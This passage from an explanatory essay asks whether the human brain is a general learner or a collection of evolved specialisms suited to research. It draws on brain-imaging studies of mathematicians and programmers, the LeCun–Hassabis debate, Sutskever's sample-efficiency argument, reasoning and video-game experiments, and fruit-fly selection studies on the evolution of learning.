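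The mathematicians got 63 per cent of the mathematical statements right and 65 per cent of the general-knowledge ones. The humanities specialists scored 64 per cent on general knowledge but only 37 per cent on mathematics, close to the 33 per cent expected from guessing. When the mathematicians thought about mathematics, activity rose on both sides of the brain in the intraparietal sulcus (a groove near the top of the head), the inferior temporal cortex and parts of the prefrontal cortex. The pattern was nearly the same for all four branches of mathematics and had essentially no overlap with the areas that process sentences.

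The pattern did overlap with areas that respond to simple subtraction and to the sight of numerals, in both groups. The result barely changed when Amalric and Dehaene removed the few statements that referred to numbers even indirectly, so mentions of numbers do not explain the overlap. Mathematicians also responded more strongly to formulas in the left temporal cortex and less strongly to faces in the right, as the recycling hypothesis would predict. The researchers warn that nobody knows whether mathematical training caused the difference in response to faces or whether that difference affects behaviour.

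Scans of adults cannot show what these areas did before training. Morfoisse, Becuwe and colleagues (2026), in *Initial organization and progressive expansion of the math-responsive brain network*, followed children from preschool into the first years of elementary school. The areas that respond to mathematical sentences were in place before schooling, with some specialisation for arithmetic and geometry. School refined this network instead of adding new areas. This supports recycling, but preschool children have already heard a lot about numbers and shapes, so the early pattern may not be entirely inherited.

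### Number circuits or general reasoning circuits?

The areas active in the mathematicians also coincide with the multiple-demand network, a set of frontal and parietal regions active during many kinds of difficult problem-solving. The 2016 result could therefore mean that mathematics reuses circuits for number and space, or that it relies on circuits people use for any unfamiliar problem.

Amalric and Dehaene doubt that the network is fully general, because even the easiest mathematical statements activated it more than the hardest ones about nature and history. But the comparison may not be quite fair. They chose facts of both kinds that people were unlikely to know by heart, but deciding whether debtors in ancient Greece became slaves may still depend more on recalling related history, and less on step-by-step deduction, than deciding whether a theorem is true. Tasks with the same error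 rate can require different amounts of reasoning. A fairer control would have been an equally unfamiliar, non-mathematical puzzle. Amalric and Dehaene themselves conclude that the network supports "flexible, abstract, and novel reasoning" and contributes little to thinking that relies on stored verbal knowledge.

Computer programming is a useful test case because it is newer than mathematics and less obviously connected with quantity. In 2020 Anna Ivanova and colleagues scanned people's brains as they worked out what short programs would do. Some programs were in Python, a text-based language, and others in ScratchJr, a picture-based language for children. Participants also solved problems with the same content written as ordinary sentences. The multiple-demand network responded strongly to code in both hemispheres. The language areas responded strongly to the sentences, but weakly or not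 at all to the code. Experienced programmers therefore seem to rely mainly on general problem-solving areas.

Before-and-after studies are more informative than studies of experts. In Scientific American's *How Does a Mathematician's Brain Differ from That of a Mere Mortal?*, the neuroscientist Daniel Ansari said it is unknown whether mathematical expertise changes how people do arithmetic or whether arithmetic lays the foundation for expertise. He suggested teaching advanced concepts to beginners and watching what changes.

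In a similar study of programming published in 2025, Yun-Fei Liu and Marina Bedny scanned students before and after a first course in Python. After the course, reading Python activated a frontal and parietal reasoning network, mainly on the left. Before the course, the same network had responded to plain English descriptions of the programs, and its activity had differed between loops (repeat this step) and conditionals (do this only if that is true). Liu and Bedny describe this as recycling, but the students reused a capacity to represent procedures and conditions, which is useful far beyond programming. An evolutionarily old brain area can still be general, so evidence of reuse does not by itself favour the view that the brain is a collection of narrow tools.

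### How much notation and teaching contribute

Both of these explanations look for the answer in the brain, but a third places much of it in the environment. *Cognitive novelties, informational form, and structural-causal explanations* defends a "niche construction approach", in which people build organised learning environments that make skills such as reading and mathematics possible. On this account, a mind much like a chimpanzee's needed only small evolutionary changes to social tolerance, self-control, working memory and attention. Those changes let people rely more on one another, and each generation inherited better materials to learn from.

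Pinker, however, sees no need to give cultural evolution a primary role in explaining human mental mechanisms, and he expects to find many genes that selection shaped for intelligence, language and sociality. If the cultural view is right, the inherited difference between humans and other apes could be small, and people without number words or schools should show very little mathematics, however able they are. Foragers often count only to small numbers, which is consistent with both accounts.

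Culture cannot explain everything, since people taught in much the same way differ greatly in ability. Wallace reported that the best mathematics students at Cambridge often scored more than thirty times as many marks as those at the bottom of the honours list. Examination marks are a poor measure of how many times better one student is than another, but the spread was clearly large. According to *Cognitive and Neural Correlates of Mathematical Giftedness in Adults and Children*, some studies connect mathematical giftedness with fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. The same review describes two people who could name the weekday of dates centuries away. Their brain activity differed considerably, and the researchers who scanned them concluded that intensive practice and choice of strategy may explain such feats.

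The psychologist David Geary's distinction between biologically primary and biologically secondary abilities helps to separate inheritance from teaching. Primary abilities, such as speech, finding one's way and a basic sense of quantity, develop in nearly all children through play and ordinary social life. Secondary abilities, such as reading and algebra, build on the primary ones but usually need instruction and deliberate practice. Geary thinks motivation differs too, because children want to talk and play but seldom want to practise long division. All research mathematics is secondary in this sense. The distinction is about how people acquire an ability and does not predict how good they can eventually become at it.

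### Multiplying 47 by 36

A sum that most adults once learned to do on paper shows how the contributions combine. Place-value notation lets the position of a digit stand for a power of ten, so that

47 × 36 = (4 × 10 + 7) × (3 × 10 + 6) = 12 × 100 + (24 + 21) × 10 + 42 = 1,692.

The inherited contribution to mathematics is a rough sense of quantity. Infants and unschooled adults have it, and Amalric and Dehaene note that the underlying circuit is present even in untrained monkeys. This sense might make someone feel that 169 is too few for 47 groups of 36, but it cannot distinguish 1,692 objects from 1,693 or provide a procedure for finding either number. Mathematical education makes it more precise, so it is not entirely fixed by inheritance.

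Place-value notation lets people work out 47 × 36, a product too large to picture, by multiplying single digits (4 × 3, 4 × 6, 7 × 3 and 7 × 6) and adding the results in the correct columns. Writing down the intermediate results reduces the strain on working memory. Roman numerals record the same numbers as XLVII and XXXVI, but their symbols don't line up in columns of ones and tens, so people can't apply this method to them directly. A schoolchild who has learned place value can therefore do sums that were laborious for able Roman adults, even though their brains were no different at birth.

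Children memorize single-digit products through practice. A child who has to count out seven sixes, instead of remembering 42, loses track of the larger calculation. *The componential nature of arithmetical cognition* describes a brain imaging study of 28 adults. The angular gyrus, a parietal region, was most active when they recalled an answer, and a wider frontal and parietal network became active when they worked the answer out. In other experiments, approximation and exact calculation also relied on partly different brain areas.

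Changing the tool can change which abilities a person uses. Experts in abacus-based mental calculation move beads on an imagined abacus, and *The Effects of Long-term Abacus Training on Topological Properties* reports that they tend to rely more on visual and spatial strategies and less on verbal ones. The trained group in that study also scored higher in mathematics than their peers. If the brain had one fixed circuit for exact arithmetic, the choice of tool should matter less.

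### What each answer implies for the mismatch

Recycling suggests a poor fit between the brain and mathematics when the reused circuit does something rather different from the new task, as in exact multiplication. Erdil estimates that the brain performs 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations per second. At that rate, the brain of a person who takes 20 seconds to multiply 47 by 36 performs at least 2 × 10¹⁵ operations in that time, while a computer finds the product with one. Most of that brain activity is unrelated to the multiplication, but the person cannot redirect it to the task. Geometry may be a better fit, because circuits for judging distance and direction already represent many of the relations it studies.

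General reasoning circuits suggest a closer fit between what evolved and what research requires. If the same network helps to plan a hunt, follow a proof and trace a program, then selection for planning hunts also improved the other two abilities, and in the terms used earlier, F and R rose together. This is the most natural reading of the programming results, so the absence of algebra in the Pleistocene is only limited evidence of a mismatch. The network may still be far from the best possible one for research. A forager's plan has few steps, so there was little selection for the ability to keep dozens of exact conditions in mind at once, as a long proof requires.

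If, as the cultural answer holds, notation, methods and institutions account for much of what science has achieved, those achievements are weaker evidence that individual brains are good at research, and there could be a lot of room to improve on those brains. But a better learning algorithm would also add less by itself, because much of the progress would still come from accumulating tools and results.

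Ease of learning is better evidence of how large the mismatch is than brain imaging, which shows where activity occurs but not how many examples or how much computation a learner needs. Children learn to speak without lessons but spend years on fractions, apparently because their priors are suited to speech and not to arithmetic. However, fractions might be hard for any learner, and comparing human skills can't rule that out because all humans have much the same evolved brain.

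## Are people general learners or specialists?

In December 2025 two AI researchers argued in public about whether human intelligence is general. Yann LeCun, who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that general intelligence does not exist, because people use the term to mean human-level intelligence and human intelligence is highly specialised. His example was chess, at which "we suck". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes both men.

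Hassabis used "general" to mean that the brain's architecture could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. In this respect he compared the brain to a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory. He did not claim that people have universal intelligence, which is the ability to act well in every environment that a computer could simulate, and he accepted that any finite system must specialise to some extent in the problems it learns from. He also said it was amazing that people had invented chess, science and the 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

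LeCun answered that the disagreement was largely about words, according to Webull, an investment platform that carries news. He conceded that the brain can in theory compute anything, but said that in practice it is highly inefficient at most computational problems.

These positions are compatible. A person with enough paper and patience can carry out the steps of any computer program by hand. A cheap computer can run any program too, including one that learns nothing, so this kind of generality doesn't show how fast something learns. Hassabis's remark about inventing chess and aircraft is better evidence because it concerns what people have learned and made.

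### Most possible problems are not worth solving

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, argues that people adapt extremely well within the range of tasks they evolved for and poorly outside it. It says people feel general because they cannot perceive their own blind spots. LeCun had made a similar point in a talk at Columbia University, where he said that the only problems people can think of are the ones they can think of (Columbia Engineering, *Meta's Yann LeCun asks how AIs will match and exceed human-level intelligence*).

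The paper says that the brain can represent only an infinitesimal fraction of possible functions. A rough count confirms this. A function of n yes-or-no inputs has to assign an answer to each of 2ⁿ combinations, so if the answer is also yes or no, there are

2^(2ⁿ) possible functions.

By Erdil's figures, the brain has 10¹⁴ synapses with 8 bits each, or 8 × 10¹⁴ bits in total, so it has at most 2^(8 × 10¹⁴) possible states. There are 2^(2⁵⁰) functions from 50 binary inputs to one binary output, which is far more than the number of states because 2⁵⁰ is about 1.1 × 10¹⁵.

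This limit is real, but it has little to do with evolution, since a computer with 100 terabytes of memory has the same limit. Nearly all of the functions the computer cannot represent are also patternless, like a table filled in by coin tosses, and no scientist would want to learn them.

Goldfeder and colleagues also rely on the No Free Lunch theorem. It implies that if every possible problem counts equally, no learning algorithm does better on average than any other. An algorithm can do better than the rest only if its assumptions fit the problems it is used on. Those assumptions may be broad or narrow. "Things that look alike usually behave alike" is useful in hunting, chemistry and much else, whereas "snakes are dangerous" is useful mainly for avoiding snakes. The theorem shows that the brain must make assumptions of some kind, but not whether they suit only the problems of foragers or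 almost any problem in a world with regular laws.

Their argument from limited resources bears more directly on research. When one artificial network learns several tasks, the tasks can compete for its capacity and make it worse at each, which researchers call negative transfer. A brain that must also walk, recognise faces and follow gossip might do worse at algebra for the same reason. The paper acknowledges, however, that learning several tasks together can help when they share an underlying structure. It has no data on whether walking and following gossip help or hinder algebra.

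Goldfeder and colleagues use Magnus Carlsen, whom many people consider the greatest chess player of all time, as their main example. Computers play far better than he does, and writing a program that beats him is no longer particularly hard. They conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards. That seems correct about his performance, but they also propose judging intelligence by how fast a system acquires new skills. On that measure, Carlsen compares well with programs that learned the game by playing against themselves, because they needed millions of games, many more than he could have played in his life.

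LeCun says people are bad at chess because they lack the speed and memory to search through many sequences of moves. In Bostrom and Sandberg's terms, this is an evolutionary restriction, since selection had to build with neurons. Even a brain that evolved purely for chess would be slow. The superiority of chess programs therefore mostly reflects the advantages of silicon, and is only weak evidence about whether selecting for fitness produced a poor learning algorithm.

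### Sutskever's argument from recent skills

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, made a stronger case for the brain's learning algorithm in Dwarkesh Patel's November 2025 podcast interview, *Ilya Sutskever*.

1. People learn from much less data than AI models do, and what they learn is more reliable in new situations.
2. Evolution might explain this by supplying useful priors. The explanation is plausible for vision, hearing and movement, which our ancestors needed for hundreds of millions of years.
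3. People also learn mathematics and coding well, and neither existed until recently, so evolution cannot have supplied priors for them.
4. Therefore people probably learn well because of some more fundamental feature of how they learn, and not mainly because of complicated priors.

Sutskever illustrates the second step with driving, an example he credits to LeCun. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, but starts with excellent vision. Sutskever believes he could recognise cars well enough to drive when he was five, although a child of that age spends most of the time at home and sees little variety. He therefore allows that evolution may explain driving. He first listed language with mathematics and coding as a recent skill, but then emphasised the other two. Language is the weakest of the three examples, because selection has had much longer to act on speech than on algebra.

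Patel pointed out that models were already better than the average person at language, mathematics and coding. Sutskever was comparing how well people and models learn these subjects, not how skilled they are, and he thought people were clearly the better learners.

*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the interview's comparisons between evolution and AI training as speculation. Sutskever cited no measurements and said he could not discuss in detail the principle he thinks the brain uses. His argument can still be tested against other explanations of why people learn mathematics.

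One is that they spend a great deal of time on it. Suppose a student has an hour of mathematics on each of 180 school days for 12 years, and then spends 1,500 hours a year on it for seven years at university. That makes

12 × 180 + 7 × 1,500 = 12,660 hours

before the student begins independent research, compared with ten hours for driving. Mathematics is a much larger subject, of course. But someone who needs 12,660 hours of carefully chosen examples, with teachers to correct mistakes, is not obviously an efficient learner.

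Even with long schooling, people learn from far less text than AI models do. A student who spent all those hours reading at 250 words a minute would read about 190 million words. Large language models train on trillions, thousands of times as many. Most of those words have nothing to do with mathematics, so the ratio for that subject is smaller and hard to calculate. Long schooling is therefore good evidence that people learn mathematics slowly, but weak evidence against Sutskever's claim that the models of 2025 learned it even more slowly.

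Another explanation is that people made mathematics and programming to suit themselves. Place-value notation spread partly because ordinary people can use it. The designers of Python wanted a language that programmers could read. Mathematicians also tend to publish and teach ideas that other mathematicians can follow, so the subject leaves out whatever people found too hard to learn. Coding is a new task but not a representative one, so people's success at it overstates how well they would learn a skill that nobody had adapted to them. The same is true if learning to code reuses older brain circuits, as the neuronal recycling hypothesis proposes. But AI models learn from the notation that people devised, so they share some of this advantage.

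The remaining explanation is selection among people. Sutskever's third step is true of the small minority who become mathematicians and programmers. The humanities specialists whom Amalric and Dehaene tested were successful academics, yet they scored only slightly above chance on advanced mathematics. They had not studied it and might have been able to learn it, but their scores show that the skill is far from universal. Sutskever remembers a fellow student who had the "it" factor, and he contrasts two imaginary programmers, one who becomes excellent after 10,000 hours of practice and one who does very well after 100. If people differ this much, most learn programming far less efficiently than a human brain can.

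A further difficulty is that evolved priors need not be about particular subjects. Sutskever describes a man who lost his emotions after brain damage. The man could still speak well and solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever suggests that emotions help people judge how well they are doing before they see the final result, as a chess player knows at once that losing a piece was bad. In machine learning, a value function makes such estimates, which can speed up learning by giving feedback before a task ends. Sutskever thinks evolution supplied part of the human value function, and that emotions work in modern life because they are simple enough to apply almost anywhere.

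If that is right, his argument excludes only evolved priors specific to mathematics and coding, and more general ones could still help with both. A built-in sense of whether things are going well would be useful in a proof as well as on a hunt, as the opposing view would predict. It could also mislead a mathematician, because an approach to a proof may feel hopeless for months and then work.

A more modest version of Sutskever's conclusion still holds. People's success in recent subjects is hard to explain if the brain is only a collection of tools for tasks our ancestors faced.

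### Logic puzzles and cheating

Behavioural tests can vary how familiar a problem is while keeping its structure the same. The psychologist Peter Wason devised the best-known of these tests. Four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the sides you can see show A, K, 4 and 7. The rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Which cards must you turn over to find out whether the rule is true?

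The answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Most people choose A and 4. Now suppose the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 18, and the cards stand for a beer drinker, a cola drinker, a 25-year-old and a 17-year-old. Most people correctly check the beer drinker and the 17-year-old. Typically, about 25 per cent of people solve abstract versions of the puzzle, though some researchers put the figure below 10 per cent. About 65 per cent solve the drinking version. Both rules have the form "if P, then Q", and testing either one requires checking P and not-Q.

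Cosmides (1989), in *The logic of social exchange*, explained such differences by natural selection. People who cooperate for mutual benefit need to notice anyone who takes the benefit without meeting the requirement. Cosmides proposed that people have evolved procedures for reasoning about social exchange, and found that they performed much better when the rule was a social contract that someone could cheat on. *Darwinian algorithms and the Wason selection task* (1993), which reports four experiments with 760 people, replicated the improvement both when participants solved several problems and when they solved only one.

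The improvement is real, but it may have nothing to do with cheating. Sperber, Cara and Girotto (1995), in *Relevance Theory explains the Selection Task*, argue that people usually work out what the rule would lead them to expect, rather than applying logic to the cards. They start with whatever comes to mind most easily, stop once the rule seems relevant enough, and then pick the cards that test those expectations. A rule about vowels and even numbers brings to mind vowels and even numbers, but a rule about under-age drinking brings to mind a 17-year-old with a beer, which happens to be the case that logic requires people to look for.

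The theory predicts that a rule that doesn't involve cheating should become easy to test if it brings an exception to mind. Suppose a birdwatcher reports a white crow and a friend replies that if a bird is a crow, it is black. The listener is already thinking of a crow that isn't black, so they should know to check the crows and the birds that aren't black. When Sperber and colleagues changed purely factual rules in this way, more than 50 per cent of answers were correct. Girotto, Kemmelmeier and colleagues (2001) later found in *Inept reasoners or pragmatic virtuosos?* that the same rule could produce either pattern of choices, whether people were checking a fact or enforcing a requirement.

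Wason's task is therefore weak evidence for an evolved cheating detector, but it still shows that people's reasoning depends heavily on what a problem brings to mind. Looking for the case that would refute a hypothesis is a basic part of science, and most people fail to do it with four cards and a one-line rule. However, the task gives them no practice or feedback, so it measures how well people do without training, not how quickly they can learn.

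### A video game without familiar objects

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured learning more directly. They built a simple game in which a player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and an enemy, collects a key and reaches a door. They told players to use the arrow keys and finish as quickly as possible, but not what the goal was or what earned a reward. They then made versions of the game that looked different but had the same layout, rewards and shortest solution. A different group of 120 people played each of the main versions.

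| Version of the game | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Objects and ladders shown as plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space filled with textures like those of platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice cream in place of spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Textured empty space, with no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
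| Plain-block objects hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All of these visual cues hidden | 20 | 40 |

Hiding all the cues made people about 11 times slower, and many participants said they could solve the game only by memorising it. So many gave up before finishing that the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25. The average may therefore understate how hard the game was for a typical person.

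A comparison with an AI agent helps to show how much of the human advantage came from these cues. The full game was too hard for the agent, so Dubey and colleagues used a smaller one. People finished it with about 3,000 key presses when it looked normal and 6,500 when it was disguised. The agent, which learned by trial and error and had a built-in tendency to explore, needed about 4 million actions for either version. That is about 1,300 times as many as people needed on the normal version and 600 times as many as on the disguised one. If hiding every cue slowed people 11-fold here too, they would need about 33,000 key presses, and the agent would still need about 120 times as many.

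On this rough calculation, recognising what is on the screen accounts for about one of the three orders of magnitude by which people beat the agent. A better learning algorithm can't explain all of the other two, because people playing the disguised game still knew that things fall, that the left arrow key moves a character left and that games have goals. When Dubey and colleagues also reversed gravity and scrambled the controls, they had great trouble finishing the game themselves, despite having played earlier versions hundreds of times. The agent also dates from 2018, so this comparison doesn't show how far people are from the best possible learner.

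Dubey and colleagues call everything a player brings to the game a prior, including knowledge that nobody inherits, such as that keys open doors. But some of the most important expectations appear early. Infants as young as two months seem to expect objects to move as connected wholes, and hiding which parts of the screen were objects slowed players more than hiding what the objects were. This fits the idea that evolution supplied a few broad expectations on which children build, although early appearance alone doesn't prove that an expectation is inherited.

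Such expectations can also make people perform worse. In another small game, 30 people saw a robot and a princess, assumed that the princess was the goal and went straight to her, missing rewards hidden elsewhere. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward. In research, too, the obvious goal or method sometimes distracts people from a better one, but a single game designed to mislead players cannot show how often this happens.

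### Short routes and long routes

Route-finding comes closest to separating ancestral usefulness from difficulty. In the travelling salesman problem, a person sees points on a plane and has to find the shortest tour that visits each once and returns to the start. For n points there are

(n − 1)! ÷ 2 possible tours,

which is 181,440 for 10 points and about 6 × 10¹⁶ for 20. People obviously don't check them all, yet they find nearly optimal tours, as *A glass-box interactive machine learning approach for solving NP-hard problems* (2017) notes in its review of earlier experiments. They seem to exploit the visible structure of the problem without realising how hard it would be to solve by calculation.

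Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, draws attention to what happens when the task is to find the longest tour instead. People do this badly. On paper the two tasks are closely related. Choose a number M larger than any distance between two points, and replace each distance d with M − d. A tour of length L then has the new length

nM − L,

so the longest tour under the old distances is the shortest under the new ones. A program that treats distances simply as numbers in a table could use the same method for both.

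People evidently don't use such a method. A good short tour roughly follows the outline of the points and never crosses itself, so a person can see much of the answer. A long tour keeps jumping from one side to the other, and its shape gives little guidance. The specialist view predicts this difference, because foragers needed short routes between patches of food and never the longest one.

Experience could produce the same difference, because everyone has spent years taking short routes and almost nobody has practised long ones. *Understanding Human-like Solutions in Combinatorial Optimization via Learning and Search* (2026) collected 20.8 million tours by 1,107 people through 150,000 sets of points, so researchers can study in detail how people choose each step. But to tell an inherited prior from a habit, they would have to give people many hours of practice at long tours and see whether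 they became as good at them as at short ones.

### Learning a subject and learning it efficiently

The dispute between LeCun and Hassabis is hard to settle partly because they are answering different questions. Hassabis is right that people can learn an enormous range of subjects, but as LeCun says, that doesn't mean they learn every subject efficiently. Suppose a person needs H examples to learn some mathematical skill, the best current AI system needs A, and the best possible learning algorithm would need B. Hassabis's claim implies that H is finite, and Sutskever's implies that H is smaller than A, but neither implies that H is close to B.

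The headroom in sample efficiency, measured in OOMs, is log₁₀(H ÷ B). If a person needs 1,000 worked examples and the best possible algorithm would need 10, the headroom is two OOMs, even if current AI needs a million. The tests described above compare people with other people, with themselves on a disguised problem, or with an existing program, so they estimate H and sometimes A, but not B.

B also depends on the range of problems the algorithm has to handle. An algorithm built for one known video game could finish it without practice, because its designer could build in the solution. Research covers a much wider range of problems, and nobody knows in advance which assumptions will help solve the open ones. The more varied the problems are, the less an algorithm can gain by specialising in them, and the smaller its advantage over a brain with broad priors is likely to be.

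## When does natural selection reward general learning?

Genes cannot encode which neighbour is honest this year, where the river has moved, or how to trap an animal that no ancestor met. The best reply to the mismatch argument is that if the problems that mattered kept changing, selection could not supply the answers. It could only improve the learning algorithm that finds them, and a good algorithm should help with chemistry as well as hunting.

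The reply is strongest for rare problems. Suppose foragers face 100 kinds of problem, and solving any one kind adds 0.1 per cent to fitness. If a specialised brain mechanism for one kind costs 0.2 per cent in energy and growth, selection will favour none of the 100. A general mechanism that solves every kind half as well gains

100 × 0.05 = 5 per cent,

and selection will favour it if it costs less than that. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how a general learner can benefit from many problems that are each too rare to justify their own machinery. Nobody's ancestors need to have met algebra for this to work. But algebra also adds nothing to the 5 per cent, so selection stops improving the mechanism once a further gain in foraging costs more than it brings in.

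### One algorithm or many programs?

In *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, Jacob Cannell argued that evolution supplied a learning procedure, a reward system, a rough architecture and a few simple circuits, and that people learn everything else, including how to reason. He published the essay in June 2015, according to *A Decade Later* (2025), an anniversary post by his company, Vast.

Cannell's case rests partly on the genome being too small to specify each of the brain's connections. Short instructions are also easier for evolution to find, and copying extra DNA takes energy.

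He also cites experiments on rewired brains. In 2000 Sharma and colleagues redirected nerves from the eyes of ferrets to the part of the cortex that normally handles hearing. That area developed features typical of visual cortex, and the ferrets could see with it, though not as well as normal. Some blind people find their way by making clicks and listening for echoes, and a 2011 brain-imaging study found that they process the clicks mainly in the part of the cortex that sighted people use for vision.

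These cases are good evidence that a patch of cortex is not committed in advance to one sense, but weaker evidence that it can learn any subject equally well. Light and sound both produce streams of signals in which neighbouring values tend to be similar, so the same built-in assumptions could help cortex learn from both and still suit algebra badly.

Critics of the essay pointed out that specialised areas are in much the same places in everyone, and that some injuries leave people permanently unable to recognise faces. They argued that another area should take over if the whole cortex used one algorithm. Cannell replied that wiring determines an area's location, since visual cortex is where signals from the eyes arrive, and that people do recover from strokes by slowly relearning what they lost. He also argued that failing to learn something does not refute his hypothesis, because an old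 computer is still general even if it is too slow for a given task. That is true, but little about efficiency follows from it, or from Hassabis's comparison of the brain to a Turing machine.

*A Decade Later* claims that progress in AI has vindicated Cannell. That progress shows general learners are possible, but it doesn't show that the brain is one. The evidence would be more relevant if brains and AI systems learned in similar ways. Many scientists have doubted that they do since Francis Crick published a sceptical article in 1989. They thought biology ruled out backpropagation, which trains an artificial network by tracing each error back to the connections responsible. The textbook *Computational Cognitive Neuroscience* disagrees and points to several long-standing proposals for how the brain could do something similar.

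John Tooby, the evolutionary psychologist who helped propose the cognitive niche, took nearly the opposite view from Cannell's. Tooby (2015), in *The Iron Law Of Intelligence*, states the law as "a program that makes you intelligent about one thing makes you stupid about others". He describes the brain as a bundle of specialized programs, or "idiot savants", each brilliant in one domain, such as spatial relations, facial expressions, contagion or the mechanics of objects. Adding more programs widens the range of problems a person can handle, but the brain must then work out which one to use, and programs can conflict. Tooby once climbed halfway up a cliff and found that his terror of falling interfered with his need to reach safety.

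Tooby concludes from this law that no master algorithm for general intelligence exists. His argument has the same weakness as the one from the No Free Lunch theorem, because a program can exploit a regularity found almost everywhere without making anyone stupid about problems they will actually meet. He argues more persuasively that selection has acted on only a tiny fraction of possible programs, since it kept those that led to behaviour that left descendants.

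Tooby's view therefore leaves a lot of room for programs better suited to research than anything in the brain. But it implies that engineers would have to find many such programs, one domain at a time, rather than a single better learning algorithm. If Cannell is right, one better algorithm could improve everything at once, but the brain's algorithm is already general, so there is less reason to expect a large mismatch.

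### When learning beats a fixed response

Learning has drawbacks, and an animal that inherits the right response doesn't need it. *Experimental Evolutionary Biology of Learning in Drosophila melanogaster* (Mery, 2003), a thesis on fruit flies, describes the most widely accepted theory, which holds that the benefits of learning outweigh its drawbacks when the best action varies from generation to generation, or even within a lifetime. In 1991, the behavioural ecologist David Stephens added a condition that an animal's experience must still be a good guide to the rest of its life.

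Consider an animal that must choose between two foods, one of them poisonous. An inherited preference is right with probability p. A learner is right with probability q but pays a cost c in time, energy and early mistakes, measured on the same scale. Learning wins if

q − c > p.

If a learner chooses correctly 90 per cent of the time (q = 0.9) and learning reduces its score by 0.2 (c = 0.2), its net score is 0.7. Selection favours learning if which food is poisonous changes so often between generations that an inherited preference is right only 60 per cent of the time (p = 0.6). If the inherited preference is right 80 per cent of the time, selection favours it over learning, even though the learner chooses correctly more often.

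Change within a lifetime reduces q. Suppose the animal correctly identifies the safe food 90 per cent of the time, but the two foods swap with probability s before it can use what it learned. Then

q = 0.9 × (1 − s) + 0.1 × s.

If s is 0.2, q falls to 0.74 and the net score to 0.54, so learning does worse even when p is 0.6. At s = 0.5, the animal might as well choose at random. In *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment*, Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo (2019) report a consensus that the predictability and timescale of change are crucial, although "change" means different things in different models.

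Natural selection may fail to produce learning even where learning would be useful. *A neural network model for the evolution of learning in changing environments* simulates animals that lose foraging time while they learn. Learning persisted under a broad range of conditions because the animals made better choices afterwards, which made up for the lost time. But an animal that starts with a random network gains nothing from experience, so its learning period can evolve towards zero before the network improves. To avoid this, the researchers fixed the number of learning episodes at 20 for the first 10,000 generations.

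### Breeding flies that learn faster

Dunlap and Stephens (2009) wrote in *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference* that "we have few hard facts about how learning evolves". The facts available then came mostly from fruit flies, which can go through 50 generations in about two years.

In an experiment whose main result was published in 2002, Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki bred populations of flies descended from 2,000 caught in Basel. In each generation, they put 150 adults from each population in a dark cage with two places to lay eggs, one made with orange juice and the other with pineapple juice. For the first three hours, one of the two also contained quinine, a bitter chemical that flies avoid. They then offered both fruits without quinine for six hours, and bred the next generation only from eggs laid in the last three of those hours on the fruit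 that had not been bitter. Flies that remembered which fruit to avoid therefore had more descendants.

The fruit made bitter with quinine alternated between generations, so an inherited preference for orange led flies to the better fruit only half the time. Eight populations went through this procedure, and eight control populations did the same without quinine. Most earlier breeding experiments had selected the best learners as parents, regardless of their other weaknesses. In this experiment, a fly could also succeed by laying more eggs, so better learning could spread only if its benefits outweighed its disadvantages.

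From about generation 15, the selected flies clearly avoided the fruit that had been bitter hours earlier. Mery estimates that by generation 23 their learning gave them a 15 per cent advantage in fitness, other things being equal. Flies without training laid about 58 per cent of their eggs on orange. Over two generations the geometric mean of their share on the right fruit was therefore

√(0.58 × 0.42) ≈ 0.49,

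and a 15 per cent improvement raises it to about 0.57. Perfect learners would score 1, so the selected flies were still far from perfect.

A test at generation 47 measured how much training the flies needed. The selected flies changed their choice after one 45-minute session with a bitter fruit. Control flies needed three sessions to learn to avoid pineapple and five to learn to avoid orange. After seven sessions the two groups performed almost identically. Selection had improved the flies' sample efficiency, perhaps by a factor of three to five, without raising the level they eventually reached. The factor is rough because it depends on when each change became statistically detectable. The selected flies also remembered for longer. They still avoided the fruit three hours after training, while the control flies had stopped by two hours.

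Mery and Kawecki reported in 2003 that this improvement made larvae worse at competing for scarce food. They put ten eggs from a selected or control population in a vial with ten eggs from a standard strain and varied the amount of yeast the larvae had to eat. With 125 milligrams, selected and control larvae competed equally well. With 50 or 25 milligrams, the selected larvae did worse. Crossing the selected populations with one another didn't restore their competitive ability, so inbreeding is an unlikely explanation. The selected larvae were weaker competitors whether or not they ever used their better learning. In a separate experiment, using the ability also had a harmful effect, as flies that faced a learning task every day laid fewer eggs.

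Later experiments found the same trade-off in reverse. When researchers bred flies to tolerate poor food as larvae, or to age more slowly, the flies became worse at learning.

Larvae of the better-learning flies competed less well for scarce food, which may explain why wild flies do not learn better. In nature, many larvae crowd into small patches of fruit, but Mery and Kawecki raised theirs in uncrowded bottles with plenty of food. Their experiment rewarded learning and largely removed one of its disadvantages, which Bostrom and Sandberg would call a changed trade-off. The flies improved too quickly to have relied mainly on new mutations, so the useful gene variants were probably already present in the Basel population, where selection had not made them common. The population could therefore evolve better learning, but most of the improvement came in the first 20 generations.

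The New York Times (2014) describes an experiment in which Kawecki and Brian Hollis instead removed a possible benefit of learning. Male flies normally fight over females and court them, but the researchers forced these flies to be monogamous. After a few dozen generations, the flies had become worse at learning. Competition for mates had apparently helped maintain their ability to learn.

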